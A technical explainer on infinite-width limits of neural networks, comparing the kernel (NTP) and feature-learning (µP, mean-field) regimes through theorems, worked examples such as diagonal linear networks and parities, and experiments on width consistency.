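If the activations in a layer of m neurons each have size about 1, the activation vector has length about √m. A matrix that maps this vector to a layer of m′ neurons should therefore stretch it by about √(m′/m), and an update must stretch it by about the same factor to change each feature by about 1. A gradient update on one example stretches that example's activation vector by exactly the update's spectral norm, because the update is an outer product with that vector. Other matrices may stretch a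 given vector by much less than their spectral norm, but a random initial matrix comes within a constant factor of it if the matrix has at least as many outputs as inputs.

For a square hidden matrix, the condition requires both the initial matrix W and its update to have a norm of about one, but their entries look very different. In the µP example with 10,000 neurons per layer, the initial entries of W have size about 0.01, and one step changes them by about 0.0001. The norms are still similar because the initial entries have random signs and mostly cancel, while the changes line up with the incoming activations and add up. So one can't tell whether a network is learning features from how far its individual weights have moved relative to their initial size.

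NTP fails the condition. Its updates to the hidden matrices have a norm of about 1/√n, and its output weights start with a norm of about one instead of the required 1/√n. Yang and colleagues derive µP from the condition with elementary linear algebra and show that no other scaling of the spectral norm is equivalent to µP.

### Following one typical neuron

The estimates above cover a step or two of training. Later, the weights, activations and gradients depend on one another, so it is hard to know which sums cancel. Yang and Hu handle this with Tensor Programs, a method from Yang's earlier papers. At every point in training, the n entries of any activation or gradient vector in a wide network look like independent draws from one distribution, so Yang and Hu can follow a single random variable Z, which represents a typical neuron.

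The method expresses all of training as a sequence of three operations: multiplying a vector by a random matrix or its transpose, applying a function to each entry, and averaging entries. Each operation has a rule for how Z changes. The Master Theorem guarantees that averages over the n neurons converge to the corresponding expectations of Z, which gives the network's output in the limit.

Two of the rules are obvious. A function applied to every entry applies to Z, and an average becomes an expectation. Matrix multiplication is harder. In the first forward pass, each entry of Wh is a sum of many independent terms and so has a normal distribution. The backward pass, however, multiplies by the transpose of W to find the gradient for the layer below. After one step, h therefore contains a multiple of Wᵀz, where z is the gradient at the second hidden layer. The next forward pass multiplies this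 by W again:

entry i of WWᵀz = zᵢ × (sum over j of Wᵢⱼ²) + (cross terms)

The sum of squares approaches one, and the cross terms approach a normal distribution. Each neuron therefore receives a copy of its own earlier gradient plus a random part. Treating W as newly sampled at every step would omit this copy and give the wrong limit.

Microsoft Research describes the Gaussian process as the limit of the first forward pass and the NTK as the limit of the first backward pass. The µP limit depends on every pass, which makes it hard to compute. Even for polynomial activations, the number of terms in the exact formula grows exponentially with the number of training steps. Yang and Hu could therefore check their formulas over only a few steps. The results matched those from networks of width 1,024 and 4,096, with 100 random initializations at each width.

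With one hidden layer and a linear activation, the µP limit is easy to compute because a finite network with as many neurons as inputs and outputs combined reproduces it exactly. The previous section's example needs two neurons. One starts with input weight 0 and output weight 1, and the other with input weight 1 and output weight 0. With a learning rate of 0.25 and no output multiplier, this network outputs 0.5, 0.773 and 0.912 after the first three training steps, the same as the infinitely wide network.

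### What the theorem assumes

The dichotomy holds for fully connected networks trained by plain stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on a few examples at a time). The number of steps, the training examples and the input dimension stay fixed as n grows.

The proof also assumes that the activation is either tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at ±1, or a smooth approximation of the ReLU. Yang and Hu expect the result to hold for most nonlinear activations, but some condition is necessary, because the linear exception from the previous section both learns features and follows a fixed kernel. This cannot happen with tanh, because doubling the learning rate in a kernel limit always doubles the first change in the output, while tanh levels off when its inputs move far enough. The proof needs this assumption only to sort the rules into two groups, and calculating the limit of a particular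 rule requires much weaker assumptions.

### Adam and other optimizers

Most large networks train with Adam or a similar optimizer, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step, Adam uses little more than the gradient's sign, so even weights with tiny gradients move. *Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023) proved that kernel limits still exist and the dichotomy still holds, under similar assumptions about activations and optimizers. The paper adds a fourth exponent, d, which rescales gradients before the optimizer processes them, so that the processing doesn't degenerate as the network widens. The value of r is still ½ for NTP and 0 for µP.

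The learning rates do change under Adam. Because Adam removes the size of the gradient, only the multiplier and the learning rate matter for r. A hidden layer in µP adds n aligned changes, so its learning rate has to fall like 1/n, whereas it stays constant under plain gradient descent. The kernel limit also takes a more general form, in which the features stay fixed but the change in the outputs is no longer proportional to the errors. For instance, if each step uses one example and only the gradient's sign, a large error and a small one produce the same change.

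Yang and Littwin also say that SP does learn features under Adam at the largest stable learning rate, which they put at about 1/n. This is right about the hidden layers, but in the example above that learning rate doesn't keep the logit bounded. Each kᵢ would move by an amount of order 1 in the direction of Vᵢ's sign, and since Vᵢ is about 1/√n in size, the n contributions to the logit would add up to about √n.

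*Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) accepts the theorem but disputes the common view that kernel limits usually perform worse than finite networks because their features are frozen. It attributes the gap to plain gradient descent instead, arguing that an infinitely wide layer already contains every feature the output weights could need. It also constructs a kernel limit with Adam-like training that closes the gap. If this result holds more widely, kernel limits need not perform poorly.

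### Other ways to reach a limit

The dichotomy covers rules that multiply settings by powers of the total width, but another way to take a limit is to extrapolate from a particular finite network. In *On the Infinite Width Limit of Neural Networks with a Standard Parameterization*, Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues (2020) wrote each layer's width as sN, where N is its width in the original network, and let s go to infinity. The initial variance stays proportional to 1/N, and a multiplier of 1/√s keeps the sums bounded. At s = 1, the network is exactly an SP network. As s grows, the NTK converges, whereas it diverges under ordinary SP.

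This limit keeps some properties of the original network that NTP loses. A layer twice as wide as its neighbor still has more influence on training, and the learning rate stays close to the one that suited the finite network. The limit still has a fixed kernel, because the multiplier and initial variance scale with s as they do in NTP. On CIFAR-10, its kernels were usually about as accurate as the NTP ones, and for fully connected networks, tuning the original widths N could make them more accurate than the NTP ones. An ordinary SP network therefore belongs to at least two sequences, one that has no kernel limit at a constant learning rate and another that has a well-behaved kernel limit.

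*Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies* (2022) connects NTP to µP through a single number s, which is 0 for NTP and 1 for µP. When s is below 1, the network still learns features if depth grows along with width. This doesn't contradict the dichotomy, which applies to networks of fixed depth.

When the task grows with the model, there can also be more than two regimes. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) studies a simpler model that learns to write a large array of numbers as a sum of products. Its possible limits depend on how the model's size, the array's size and the initial weights grow relative to one another. Some resemble the kernel and mean-field limits. In another, the initial weights are so large that the model shrinks toward zero for most of training and the target has almost no effect. Yarotsky and colleagues write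 that a complete classification of large-scale regimes with explicit solutions is still an open problem for neural networks.

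## If both limits fit the training data, do they learn the same thing?

In the earlier example with a single input number, the kernel limit and the mean-field limit learned the same function because one training example left nothing else to learn. But a network with more weights than examples can usually fit a real training set in many ways that disagree on new inputs, so two networks can both reach the lowest possible training loss and still make different predictions. The parameterization helps determine which of these functions a network finds. For some tasks, one limit could learn from a modest number of examples while the other would need an astronomical number.

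### When training reaches zero loss

The proofs that training succeeds are much stronger for the kernel limit. With squared loss and a small enough learning rate, the training error shrinks exponentially if two conditions hold. The smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix, λ_min, must be positive, and the network must be wide enough to keep its kernel nearly fixed. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier proofs for deep networks under SP require a width proportional to the square of the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, that is 2.5 billion neurons for 50,000 images.

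The argument holds for any labels, including randomly shuffled ones, where there is nothing to learn. Zero training loss alone is therefore no evidence that a network will do well on new data.

For the mean-field limit with one hidden layer, the main result comes from Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*. They proved that if the distribution of neurons converges during training, it converges to a global minimizer of the loss. The theorem has three main conditions:

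- The loss is a convex function of the network's output, as the squared and logistic losses are.
- The network is homogeneous, which means for instance that doubling a neuron's output weight doubles its contribution.
- The initial neurons are spread out enough to cover every direction.

These conditions prevent training from stalling. Suppose the neurons have settled into a distribution that does not minimize the loss. By convexity, adding a little of some kind of neuron, perhaps one the network lacks, would lower the loss. Because the initial neurons cover every direction, and training preserves this coverage in the sense the proof needs, some neurons always lie close to that kind. Homogeneity lets their contribution grow until the network leaves the stalled state.

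The theorem gives neither a convergence rate nor the number of neurons needed. It also assumes convergence, because Chizat and Bach could not find useful assumptions that rule out endless movement. In a small experiment, they generated labels with a four-neuron ReLU network and trained other networks to match it. Training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100.

The loss in this theorem can be the expected loss on new data only if every gradient is computed over the whole data distribution, which amounts to having unlimited data. With a finite training set, the theorem concerns the lowest training loss.

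For deep networks under µP, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that the features of different training examples stay linearly independent at every step, even though they change substantially. This matters because a full-batch gradient step changes the output weights in proportion to

r₁ × (features of x₁) + r₂ × (features of x₂) + … + r_P × (features of x_P)

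where P is the number of training examples and rᵢ is the error on example i. If the weights stop changing, this sum must be zero, and for linearly independent features that is only possible if every error is zero. Any point where training stops is therefore a global minimum of the training loss.

The proof requires a smooth activation such as tanh and excludes some special arrangements of the training inputs. Like Chizat and Bach's theorem, it assumes convergence, and it requires the weights to stay exactly the same from some step on. Gradient descent usually approaches its endpoint without reaching it, and features that are independent at every step could still become dependent in the limit. With the logistic loss, the errors never reach zero, so the weights cannot stop changing.

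Chen and colleagues also trained networks with three hidden layers on ten CIFAR-10 images under four parameterizations, at widths from 8 to 4,096. The training loss fell below 0.05 in every case, but the features differed. Under SP and NTP, the features changed less during training as width grew. Under a deep version of the mean-field rule, they changed but became nearly dependent on one another. The features both changed and stayed diverse only under µP.

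Tsipory and colleagues proved a bound on the expected training loss of deep networks that holds even when the weights move far from their initial values. They add random noise to gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), along with a penalty that pulls the weights toward zero and is matched to their initial distribution. They then use an argument modeled on the second law of thermodynamics to limit how far the distribution of weights can drift from the initial one. Events that are extremely unlikely at initialization, such as a λ_min close to zero, therefore stay unlikely throughout training, and the expected training loss falls exponentially to a floor. The floor gets lower as the noise decreases and the width increases.

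This result covers SP and NTP, but its proof fails under µP because the bound imposes two contradictory conditions. The inverse of the noise level must be at least about the width times the number of examples, and the width must be at least about that inverse times the number of examples. The evidence that the noisy networks leave the lazy regime comes from an experiment with one hidden layer. For deep feature-learning networks under µP, Chen and colleagues' theorem therefore still depends on the assumption that training converges.

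### Two exact fits to one example

A model with only a few weights is enough to show how two networks can fit the same data and disagree elsewhere. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a linear function whose coefficients are differences of squares:

f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d, with βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ²

Training adjusts the p's and q's, which all start at the same value α, so every coefficient βᵢ starts at zero. The model is a "diagonal" linear network, in which each input has its own hidden neurons. It can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression, since a difference of two squares can equal any number.

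Take two inputs and a single training example, x = (1, 2) with target 2. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, pᵢ grows exponentially and qᵢ shrinks exponentially, both at a rate proportional to xᵢ. This gives

βᵢ = α² × (e^(2sxᵢ) − e^(−2sxᵢ))

where s builds up with the error over the course of training. Training stops when β₁ + 2β₂ = 2.

If α is large, a tiny s is enough to fit the example. The exponentials are then almost linear, so βᵢ is proportional to xᵢ and the coefficients end up at (0.4, 0.8). If α is small, the p's have to grow by a large factor. The second input is twice as large as the first, so the second p's growth factor is the square of the first's. By the time the network fits the example, β₂ is close to 1 and β₁ is still close to zero.

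| Initialization scale α | β₁ | β₂ | Prediction for (1, 2) | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.400 | 0.800 | 2 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 2 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 2 | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 2 | 0.010 |
| Approaching zero | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Every row fits the training example exactly, but the predictions for the new input (1, 0) range from 0.4 to 0.

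Woodworth and colleagues prove the general rule for any number of inputs and examples, provided that training fits the data. At the large-α extreme, training finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as kernel regression with a linear kernel would. At the small-α extreme, it finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, a rule that no fixed kernel can reproduce. In the example, (0.4, 0.8) has the smaller sum of squares (0.8 against 1), while (0, 1) has the smaller sum of absolute values (1 against 1.2).

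Which solution predicts better depends on the task. If only a few inputs matter, the small-α solution needs far fewer examples. With r relevant inputs out of d, it needs a number proportional to r log d, compared with d for the kernel solution. Ignoring constants, that is about 90 examples against 10,000 when 10 of 10,000 inputs are relevant. If the true coefficients were (0.4, 0.8), the kernel solution would be the right one. Training also takes longer when α is very small, because it has to leave a saddle point of the loss at zero.

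The kernel solution also depends on the relative sizes of the initial weights. If the weights for the first input start twice as large as those for the second, the large-α limit moves from (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 0.5), and the prediction for (1, 0) rises from 0.4 to 1. The small-α limit stays at (0, 1). In the kernel regime, the initialization determines how strongly training favors each input, and training cannot change this.

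### From initialization scale to width

The table varies the initialization scale and keeps the width fixed, so its two extremes are not infinite-width limits. Woodworth and colleagues also analyzed a version in which each input has n hidden neurons of its own. Its limit depends on the size of the initial output multiplied by √n. As the network widens, it approaches the kernel extreme if this product goes to infinity and the small-α extreme if the product goes to zero.

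Under NTP, the initial output is about one, so the product grows like √n. Under the mean-field rule, the initial output is about 1/√n and the product stays constant, which puts the network between the two extremes. For the example above, with initial weights of variance one, the infinitely wide mean-field network has coefficients of about (0.379, 0.811). It predicts 0.38 for the input (1, 0), while the NTP limit predicts 0.4 on average over initializations.

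Here the two limits almost agree. But if all the initial weights are ten times smaller, the mean-field prediction falls to about 0.07, while the NTP average stays at 0.4. A parameterization doesn't fix constants such as the scale of the initial weights, so knowing that a network follows the mean-field rule is not enough to tell which solution it will find.

### Why pretraining does not help in the kernel limit

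Many practitioners first train a network on a task with plenty of data and then train it further on a task with less. This works if the first task teaches the network features that are useful for the second. Practitioners commonly keep the hidden layers and replace the output weights with new random ones.

In the kernel limit, this procedure has no benefit. Yang and Hu showed that training changes the hidden activations by an amount that vanishes as width grows. In the limit, a pretrained network with new output weights therefore has the same kernel and the same distribution of initial outputs as an untrained network. These determine how it trains, so it learns the second task just as an untrained network would.

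If we keep the old output weights, something does carry over. The network starts from the old function and adds a correction:

new function = old function + (kernel fit to the old function's errors on the new examples)

This helps if the old function already gives nearly the right answers. It can hurt if the two tasks share features but use them differently. Suppose the correct coefficients are (1, 0) for the first task and (−1, 0) for the second, so both tasks depend only on the first input, but with opposite signs. The second task has one training example, x = (1, 1) with target −1.

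| Network | Coefficients after the second task | Prediction for (1, 0), correct answer −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel limit, no pretraining | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |
| Kernel limit, pretrained, new output weights | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |
| Kernel limit, pretrained, old output weights | (0, −1) | 0 |
| Diagonal network with small α, pretrained, new output weights | (−1, 0) | −1 |

The last row shows what feature learning adds. Each coefficient in that network is an input weight times an output weight. Pretraining leaves an input weight of about 1 on the first input and close to 0 on the second. New output weights that start near zero can then use only the first input, which is the right one.

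John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the general conclusion in a discussion of a post on the Alignment Forum. He argued that the theorem is about individual neurons, but researchers who study the inner workings of networks often find meaningful features in linear combinations of many activations. Such a combination might change even though no single neuron does. The post's author replied that adding up more neurons also makes the original total larger, so the change would still be negligible by comparison. Wentworth answered that this holds for random combinations, but the relevant ones are not random. The author then agreed that some combinations do change, including the one that weights each neuron by its effect on the output.

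The earlier NTP example with 10,000 neurons and a linear activation supports both of them. If we add up the preactivations with random signs and divide by √n, the total typically changes by about 0.0025 in the first training step. If we use the initial output weights as coefficients instead of random signs, the total changes by 0.25, and this change is the same at any width.

Wentworth was therefore right that features in this sense can change in the kernel limit. But this does not restore transfer, because the kernel averages over all the neurons, and a change in one combination out of 10,000 hardly affects that average. New output weights therefore learn from the changed combination no faster than from any other. Wentworth also pointed out that a different starting point can speed up training and affect which of many solutions it finds. The author accepted this and settled on the weaker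 claim that the kernel limit does the least transfer possible. This is the third row of the table, where the old answers carry over but the kernel stays the same.

### Parities

The fixed kernel also limits what a network can learn from scratch. The standard example is a parity function. The input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the target is the product of k of them. The learner starts with no information about which k numbers matter.

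A small network with one hidden layer of k neurons can compute a parity, because the answer depends only on how many of the k relevant numbers are −1. Neuron j outputs 1 if at least j of the relevant numbers are −1, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying these outputs by the weights −2, +2, −2 and so on, then adding the results to 1, gives the product of the relevant numbers.

Kernel regression, by contrast, needs an enormous number of examples when k is large. With P training examples, its prediction is a linear combination of the P functions K(x, x₁), …, K(x, x_P), whatever the labels are. These functions span a space of at most P dimensions. Any two different parities are uncorrelated over the set of all inputs, so they are orthogonal as functions. The best approximation to each parity within the span explains some share of that parity's variance. Summed over all parities, these shares come to at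 most P, because the parities are orthogonal and the span has at most P dimensions.

With d = 30 and k = 15, there are 155,117,520 possible parities, and kernel regression needs at least 78 million examples to explain even half the variance of an average parity. This average applies to every parity because an untrained network with independent random weights treats all inputs alike, so with random training data no choice of 15 inputs is easier to learn than another. If k is half of d, the number of parities grows almost as fast as 2ᵈ, and therefore faster than any fixed power of d. With d = 30 and k = 3 there are only 4,060, so the obstacle is serious only when the number of relevant inputs grows with d.

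A network that can change its features can also fail where the kernel fails. The target parity affects the gradient of the expected squared loss only through its correlations with the derivatives of the network's output. No function can have a sizable correlation with more than a few of 155 million uncorrelated parities, so at initialization the gradient is almost the same for nearly all of them and contains little information about which inputs matter. The training examples contain enough information to identify the parity, but gradient descent may be unable to extract it.

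### What an infinitely wide mean-field network can learn

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) separates these two issues by replacing gradient descent with Bayesian learning. The learner starts from the distribution of randomly initialized networks, called the prior. It multiplies each network's probability by a factor that falls exponentially with its training loss, then draws a network from the resulting distribution. Under NTP-like scaling, this learner reduces to kernel regression in the infinite-width limit. Vaintrob and Hänni ask which tasks it can learn under mean-field scaling.

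They measure the difficulty of a target function y by its reduced entropy. Leaving aside a technicality about the limit, this is

s(y, ε) = limit as n → ∞ of −(1/n) × log(probability that a random network of width n has expected squared error at most ε on y)

The probability falls roughly like e^(−ns). If s were 0.5, it would be about e⁻⁵⁰ at 100 neurons and about e⁻⁵⁰⁰ at 1,000. It falls with width because the output is an average over neurons, and in a random network this average is close to zero. To produce some other function, the neurons must collectively depart from their usual distribution, and s measures how improbable that departure is per neuron. Every target on d binary inputs has a finite reduced entropy s, since a large enough network can memorize all 2ᵈ answers, but for some targets s may be exponentially large in d.

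The main theorem is about families of targets with more and more inputs. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of d, which is the usual dividing line in complexity theory between feasible and infeasible. At a fixed depth, the following four statements are equivalent:

- The infinitely wide mean-field learner reaches a small expected error from polynomially many examples.
- A mean-field learner of polynomial width does so from polynomially many examples.
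- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with a small error.
- The reduced entropy of the target is polynomial.

Parities meet the third condition because a network with k hidden neurons can compute them. By the theorem, the infinitely wide mean-field learner can learn any parity from polynomially many examples, while the kernel limit cannot when k grows in proportion to d. The theorem also implies that having infinitely many neurons gives the mean-field learner no such advantage over a network of polynomial width.

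### Cloning and subsampling

The proof has to move between small networks and infinitely wide ones in both directions. Vaintrob and Hänni get from a small network to a wide one by cloning neurons. Suppose a network with W neurons per layer computes the target. They divide each layer of a much wider network into W groups and fill each group with approximate copies of one neuron from the small network.

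The copies do not have to be exact. A hidden neuron in the wide network may have a million incoming weights, but it behaves like the original if its average incoming weight from each of the W groups is close to the right value. Differences between weights within a group mostly have no effect, because the neurons in a group have nearly the same activation. Including the input weights and the output weight, at most d + W + 1 numbers per neuron need to be close to particular values. For 30 inputs and W = 10, that is 41 numbers. This count does not grow with the width of the wide network, so a target that a small network can compute has a low reduced entropy.

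An infinitely wide network is a distribution of neurons, so the natural way to shrink it is to subsample, drawing a limited number of neurons from that distribution. A potential problem is that training shapes the distribution and could in principle spread what the network learns thinly over a huge number of directions. The proof shows that this is not a problem for targets with low reduced entropy.

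Each hidden layer has a kernel, the average product of its activations on two inputs, and the eigenvalues of this kernel add up to at most one. At most 100 directions can therefore have an eigenvalue of 0.01 or more. The smaller network reproduces what the sampled neurons do along these "active" directions. Along the other directions, which Vaintrob and Hänni call "lazy", it uses fresh random values from the prior instead, which hardly changes the output because the data have so little influence there. The error is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue cutoff, so lowering the cutoff can make the error as small as desired, but also adds active directions.

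The resulting network has polynomial width and nearly matches the infinitely wide one on every possible input. This is also why the infinitely wide network does well on new data. With enough examples, training error and expected error nearly agree for all networks of polynomial size at once, because these networks have only polynomially many weights. An infinitely wide network that nearly matches one of them on every input must then have a similar expected error.

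### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem compares which tasks the learners can master, and two learners that both master a task may still give different outputs for individual inputs. It also assumes that inputs are drawn uniformly from all lists of +1s and −1s and that activations are bounded, which excludes the ReLU.

A more important restriction is that the theorem is about Bayesian learning. It limits the data a learner needs, but not the computing time, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that a practical training algorithm finds the distribution their learner samples from. Parities show how large the gap between the Bayesian learner and gradient descent could be, since the Bayesian learner can learn them from few examples, while gradient descent starts with almost no signal.

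The theorem also holds only at a fixed depth, and its bounds on width and on the number of examples have exponents proportional to that depth. Doubling the depth roughly squares each bound, so a bound of a million would become a trillion. For networks with dozens of layers, the theorem therefore gives no useful estimate of the width needed.

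## Do trained networks behave like either limit?

Theory gives no useful estimate of how wide a practical network must be to come close to its limit, so we have to find out by experiment. In a few simple cases, researchers can compute the limit exactly and compare finite networks with it. Otherwise, they can only train networks of increasing width and see whether the results converge. On the evidence so far, networks trained under µP approach a feature-learning limit at widths used in practice when the task is easy or training is short. The evidence is weaker for language models trained for a long time.

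### Word analogies

Yang and Hu first tested the two limits on Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as lists of numbers. A network with one hidden layer learns to predict a missing word from the words around it. After training, the hidden activations for each word are used as that word's vector. To find the word that is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman", which should be "king", the program subtracts the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man", adds the vector for "queen", and picks the word whose vector has the largest inner product with the result.

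They trained on two extracts from Wikipedia, text8 with 71,291 distinct words and the larger fil9 with 142,276. The activation was linear, so they could compute the µP limit exactly. The limit for text8 is the same as a finite network with 142,582 neurons and a special initialization, by the equivalence described earlier. The table gives the share of analogies answered correctly.

| | Kernel limit | µP, width 256 | µP, width 1,024 | µP limit |
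|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 0.0% | 41.58% | 42.56% | 43.31% |
| fil9 | 0.0% | 54.24% | 55.69% | 56.45% |

The zero scores follow from the theory. In the kernel limit the hidden activations keep their random initial values, so the program picks a word at random and is right about once in 71,000 questions on text8. Any model with frozen random features would fail a test that uses the hidden layer directly, so the zeros don't measure how well the kernel limit would predict missing words.

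Making a finite network four times wider reduces its score's distance from the µP limit's from 1.73 to 0.75 percentage points on text8, and from 2.21 to 0.76 on fil9. Even with 256 neurons, the network reaches 96% of the limit's score on both datasets.

### Learning a character from one example

The second test used Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network takes 20 gradient steps on one drawing of each of five characters, then must classify new drawings of the same five. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

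Before the test, a method called MAML trains the network on many tasks of this kind. In each task, the network's weights are updated with a gradient step on the example drawings, and the loss is then measured on new ones. MAML uses the gradient of that loss to adjust the weights the network started the task with. Over many tasks, this finds starting weights from which a few steps are enough to learn new characters.

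This is a fairer test of the kernel limit, because the output weights carry over from practice and only the outputs are scored. The kernel limit of a linear network still got only 41.68% right, while a linear µP network with just 8 neurons got 64.54%. Yang and Hu found that accuracy approached that of the µP limit from below at widths up to 8,192. The linear µP limit also clearly beat the kernel limits of ReLU networks, so on this task learning features mattered more than having a nonlinear activation.

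Both linear models can compute only linear functions of the pixels, so the gap must come from how they adapt to a new task, which depends on the NTK. In the kernel limit, the NTK of two drawings x and x′ is always proportional to x·x′, the inner product of the raw pixels. In a finite network with input weights U, part of the NTK is (Ux)·(Ux′). Practice can change U so that this part gives more weight to the strokes that distinguish characters.

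### Exact kernels on image data

Arora and colleagues (2019) worked out how to compute the NTK of an infinitely wide convolutional network exactly and tested it on CIFAR-10 image classification. The kernel did worse than the corresponding finite networks. Because the calculation was exact, the shortfall could not come from approximating the kernel with too few neurons. Microsoft Research cites this result as evidence that practical networks do not converge to the kernel limit.

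However, *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee et al., 2020) found that kernels outperformed finite fully connected networks but did worse than finite convolutional ones. It also found that large learning rates made finite networks depart from the kernel predictions, as the catapult effect would suggest.

A comparison at one dataset size can also understate the difference. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) found that error can fall faster for networks than for their kernels as the training set grows. If, for illustration, a network's error fell like P to the power −0.3 and a kernel's like P to the power −0.2, where P is the number of examples, going from a thousand examples to a million would divide the network's error by about 8 and the kernel's by about 4. A kernel that matched the network on the small dataset would have about twice the network's error on the large one. Wenger and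 colleagues (2023) also reported a gap between NTK theory and the behavior of practical networks.

These results left open whether infinite width itself was the problem. Computing the µP limit of a deep nonlinear network for a full training run requires too much computation, so nobody could test it on CIFAR-10 directly. *Efficient Computation of Deep Nonlinear Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features* instead computes the π-limit, a feature-learning limit of a modified form of gradient descent. The π-limit outperformed normally trained finite networks on both CIFAR-10 and Omniglot, so infinitely wide networks can do well on these tasks if they learn features. But the π-limit uses a different training method, so its success doesn't show that normally trained networks converge to it.

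### Is the optimizer to blame?

In *Infinite Width Models That Work*, Luke Sernau of Google DeepMind argues that frozen features are not the main reason for the kernels' weakness. Describe each neuron in the last hidden layer by the weights ω that determine its activation g(ω, x). An infinitely wide layer is then a density ρ(ω) of neurons, and the network's output is

f(x) = ∫ ρ(ω) M(ω) g(ω, x) dω

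where M(ω) is the output weight of neurons of type ω. Training the hidden layers changes the density ρ. But the output depends only on the product of ρ and M, so changing M can have the same effect. For example, if training would have doubled the number of neurons of some type, we can instead double the output weights of those already there. This works as long as the initial density is positive everywhere, so that every type of neuron is present from the start.

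The argument shows that an infinitely wide layer with frozen features can represent whatever a trained one can, but not that training will find the same function from the same data. Sernau adds that gradient descent on the output weights keeps making progress whenever a change to the features would have lowered the loss, but this claim is about the training loss, not predictions on new inputs.

A better optimizer would not help on parities, for instance. The earlier bound of 78 million examples for parities of 15 out of 30 inputs holds for any predictor that is a weighted sum of kernel values at the training inputs. Sernau's Adam-like kernel model still predicts with such a sum, only with different coefficients.

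Sernau's experiment used a six-layer transformer, the standard architecture for language models, trained for 40,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text. Each layer of a transformer contains attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, followed by a small fully connected network. Sernau compared four versions of the fully connected part:

- an ordinary one, with all its weights trained
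- one with its first weight matrix frozen, so that it could not learn features
- a kernel model of the same width, based on plain gradient descent
- a kernel model of the same width, based on an Adam-like rule

The plain kernel model did worse than the network with frozen features, even though neither could learn features in this part of the transformer. The Adam-like kernel model closely tracked the frozen network across a wide range of widths. This is good evidence that the optimizer accounts for some of the kernels' poor performance.

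The experiment is much weaker evidence that feature learning doesn't matter. The Adam-like model matched the frozen network, but this doesn't show how the model compares with the ordinary network as width grows. Sernau expects those two to converge at infinite width but leaves the test to future work. The experiment also kept the attention layers, so the transformer as a whole could still learn features. Its kernel covers only the training of the output weights. The full NTK has a second term from training the hidden weights, which accounted for half of the output's change in the earlier linear example.

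The Omniglot results also suggest that the optimizer isn't the complete explanation. Yang and Hu trained the kernel and µP models with the same method and tuned the learning rate for each, but the gap was still more than 20 percentage points.

### Comparing µP networks of different widths

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough test of the feature-learning limit on realistic tasks in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained µP networks of increasing width to find the point at which further widening stops making a difference. The image models were ResNets, a common type of deep convolutional network, and the language models were transformers. In most runs the networks saw each training example only once or a few times, which keeps memorization from distorting the comparison.

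| Task | Length of training | Width at which loss curves nearly agree |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M, five million small images | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet, a large set of photographs | Four passes, with heavily altered copies | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, Wikipedia articles | One pass | About 4,000 |

All three widths are within the range people use. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has a width of 12,288.

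Two networks can have the same average loss but make different mistakes, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the logits for individual test images and words. As width increased, these logits got steadily closer to those of the widest network. The same was true of the internal representations. The preactivations in a ResNet are normally distributed at initialization. Training on CIFAR-5M clearly changed the shape of their distribution, but the new shape was almost the same at every width. In the transformers, the attention matrices, which record how much each position draws on every other, also became similar across widths.

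Early in training on CIFAR-5M, even the way the loss rose and fell with particular batches of images was the same at different widths.

Width alone does not produce this agreement. Vyas and colleagues did not find it under NTP, which also has an infinite-width limit. Atanasov and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that study, conclude that µP networks approach their limit at practical scales but NTP networks do not. So a wide NTP network may poorly approximate both its own limit and the µP limit.

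### Does the sequence have a limit at all?

Nobody can compute the µP limit for networks like these, so Vyas and colleagues used the widest network they had trained in its place. This leaves a gap in the argument, because the difference between each network and the next wider one can shrink toward zero without the sequence converging. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without bound even though its terms shrink toward zero.

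To address this, they fitted the training loss at different widths n with the formula

loss = C × n^(−β) + D

where D is the predicted loss at infinite width. The fit was excellent for both ImageNet and Wikitext-103 (R² above 0.99), with β well above zero. If β were close to zero, the loss would change roughly like the logarithm of the width and there would be little reason to expect a limit. The fit supports convergence, although a formula with three adjustable constants is flexible, and D is an extrapolation beyond any width they trained.

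The value of β also differed between tasks and was far from 1, whereas theories that treat a finite network as the infinite one plus a small correction predict β = 1 for every task. Halving the remaining gap in loss takes twice the width if β = 1 and four times the width if β = 0.5. So even if the networks have a limit, these theories do not describe how the networks approach it late in training.

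### Longer training and repeated data

The widths in the table apply only to the lengths of training shown there. On ImageNet and on text, networks of different widths start with almost the same loss, and then the narrower ones fall behind, the narrowest first. The longer the training, the wider a network has to be to stay close to the limit.

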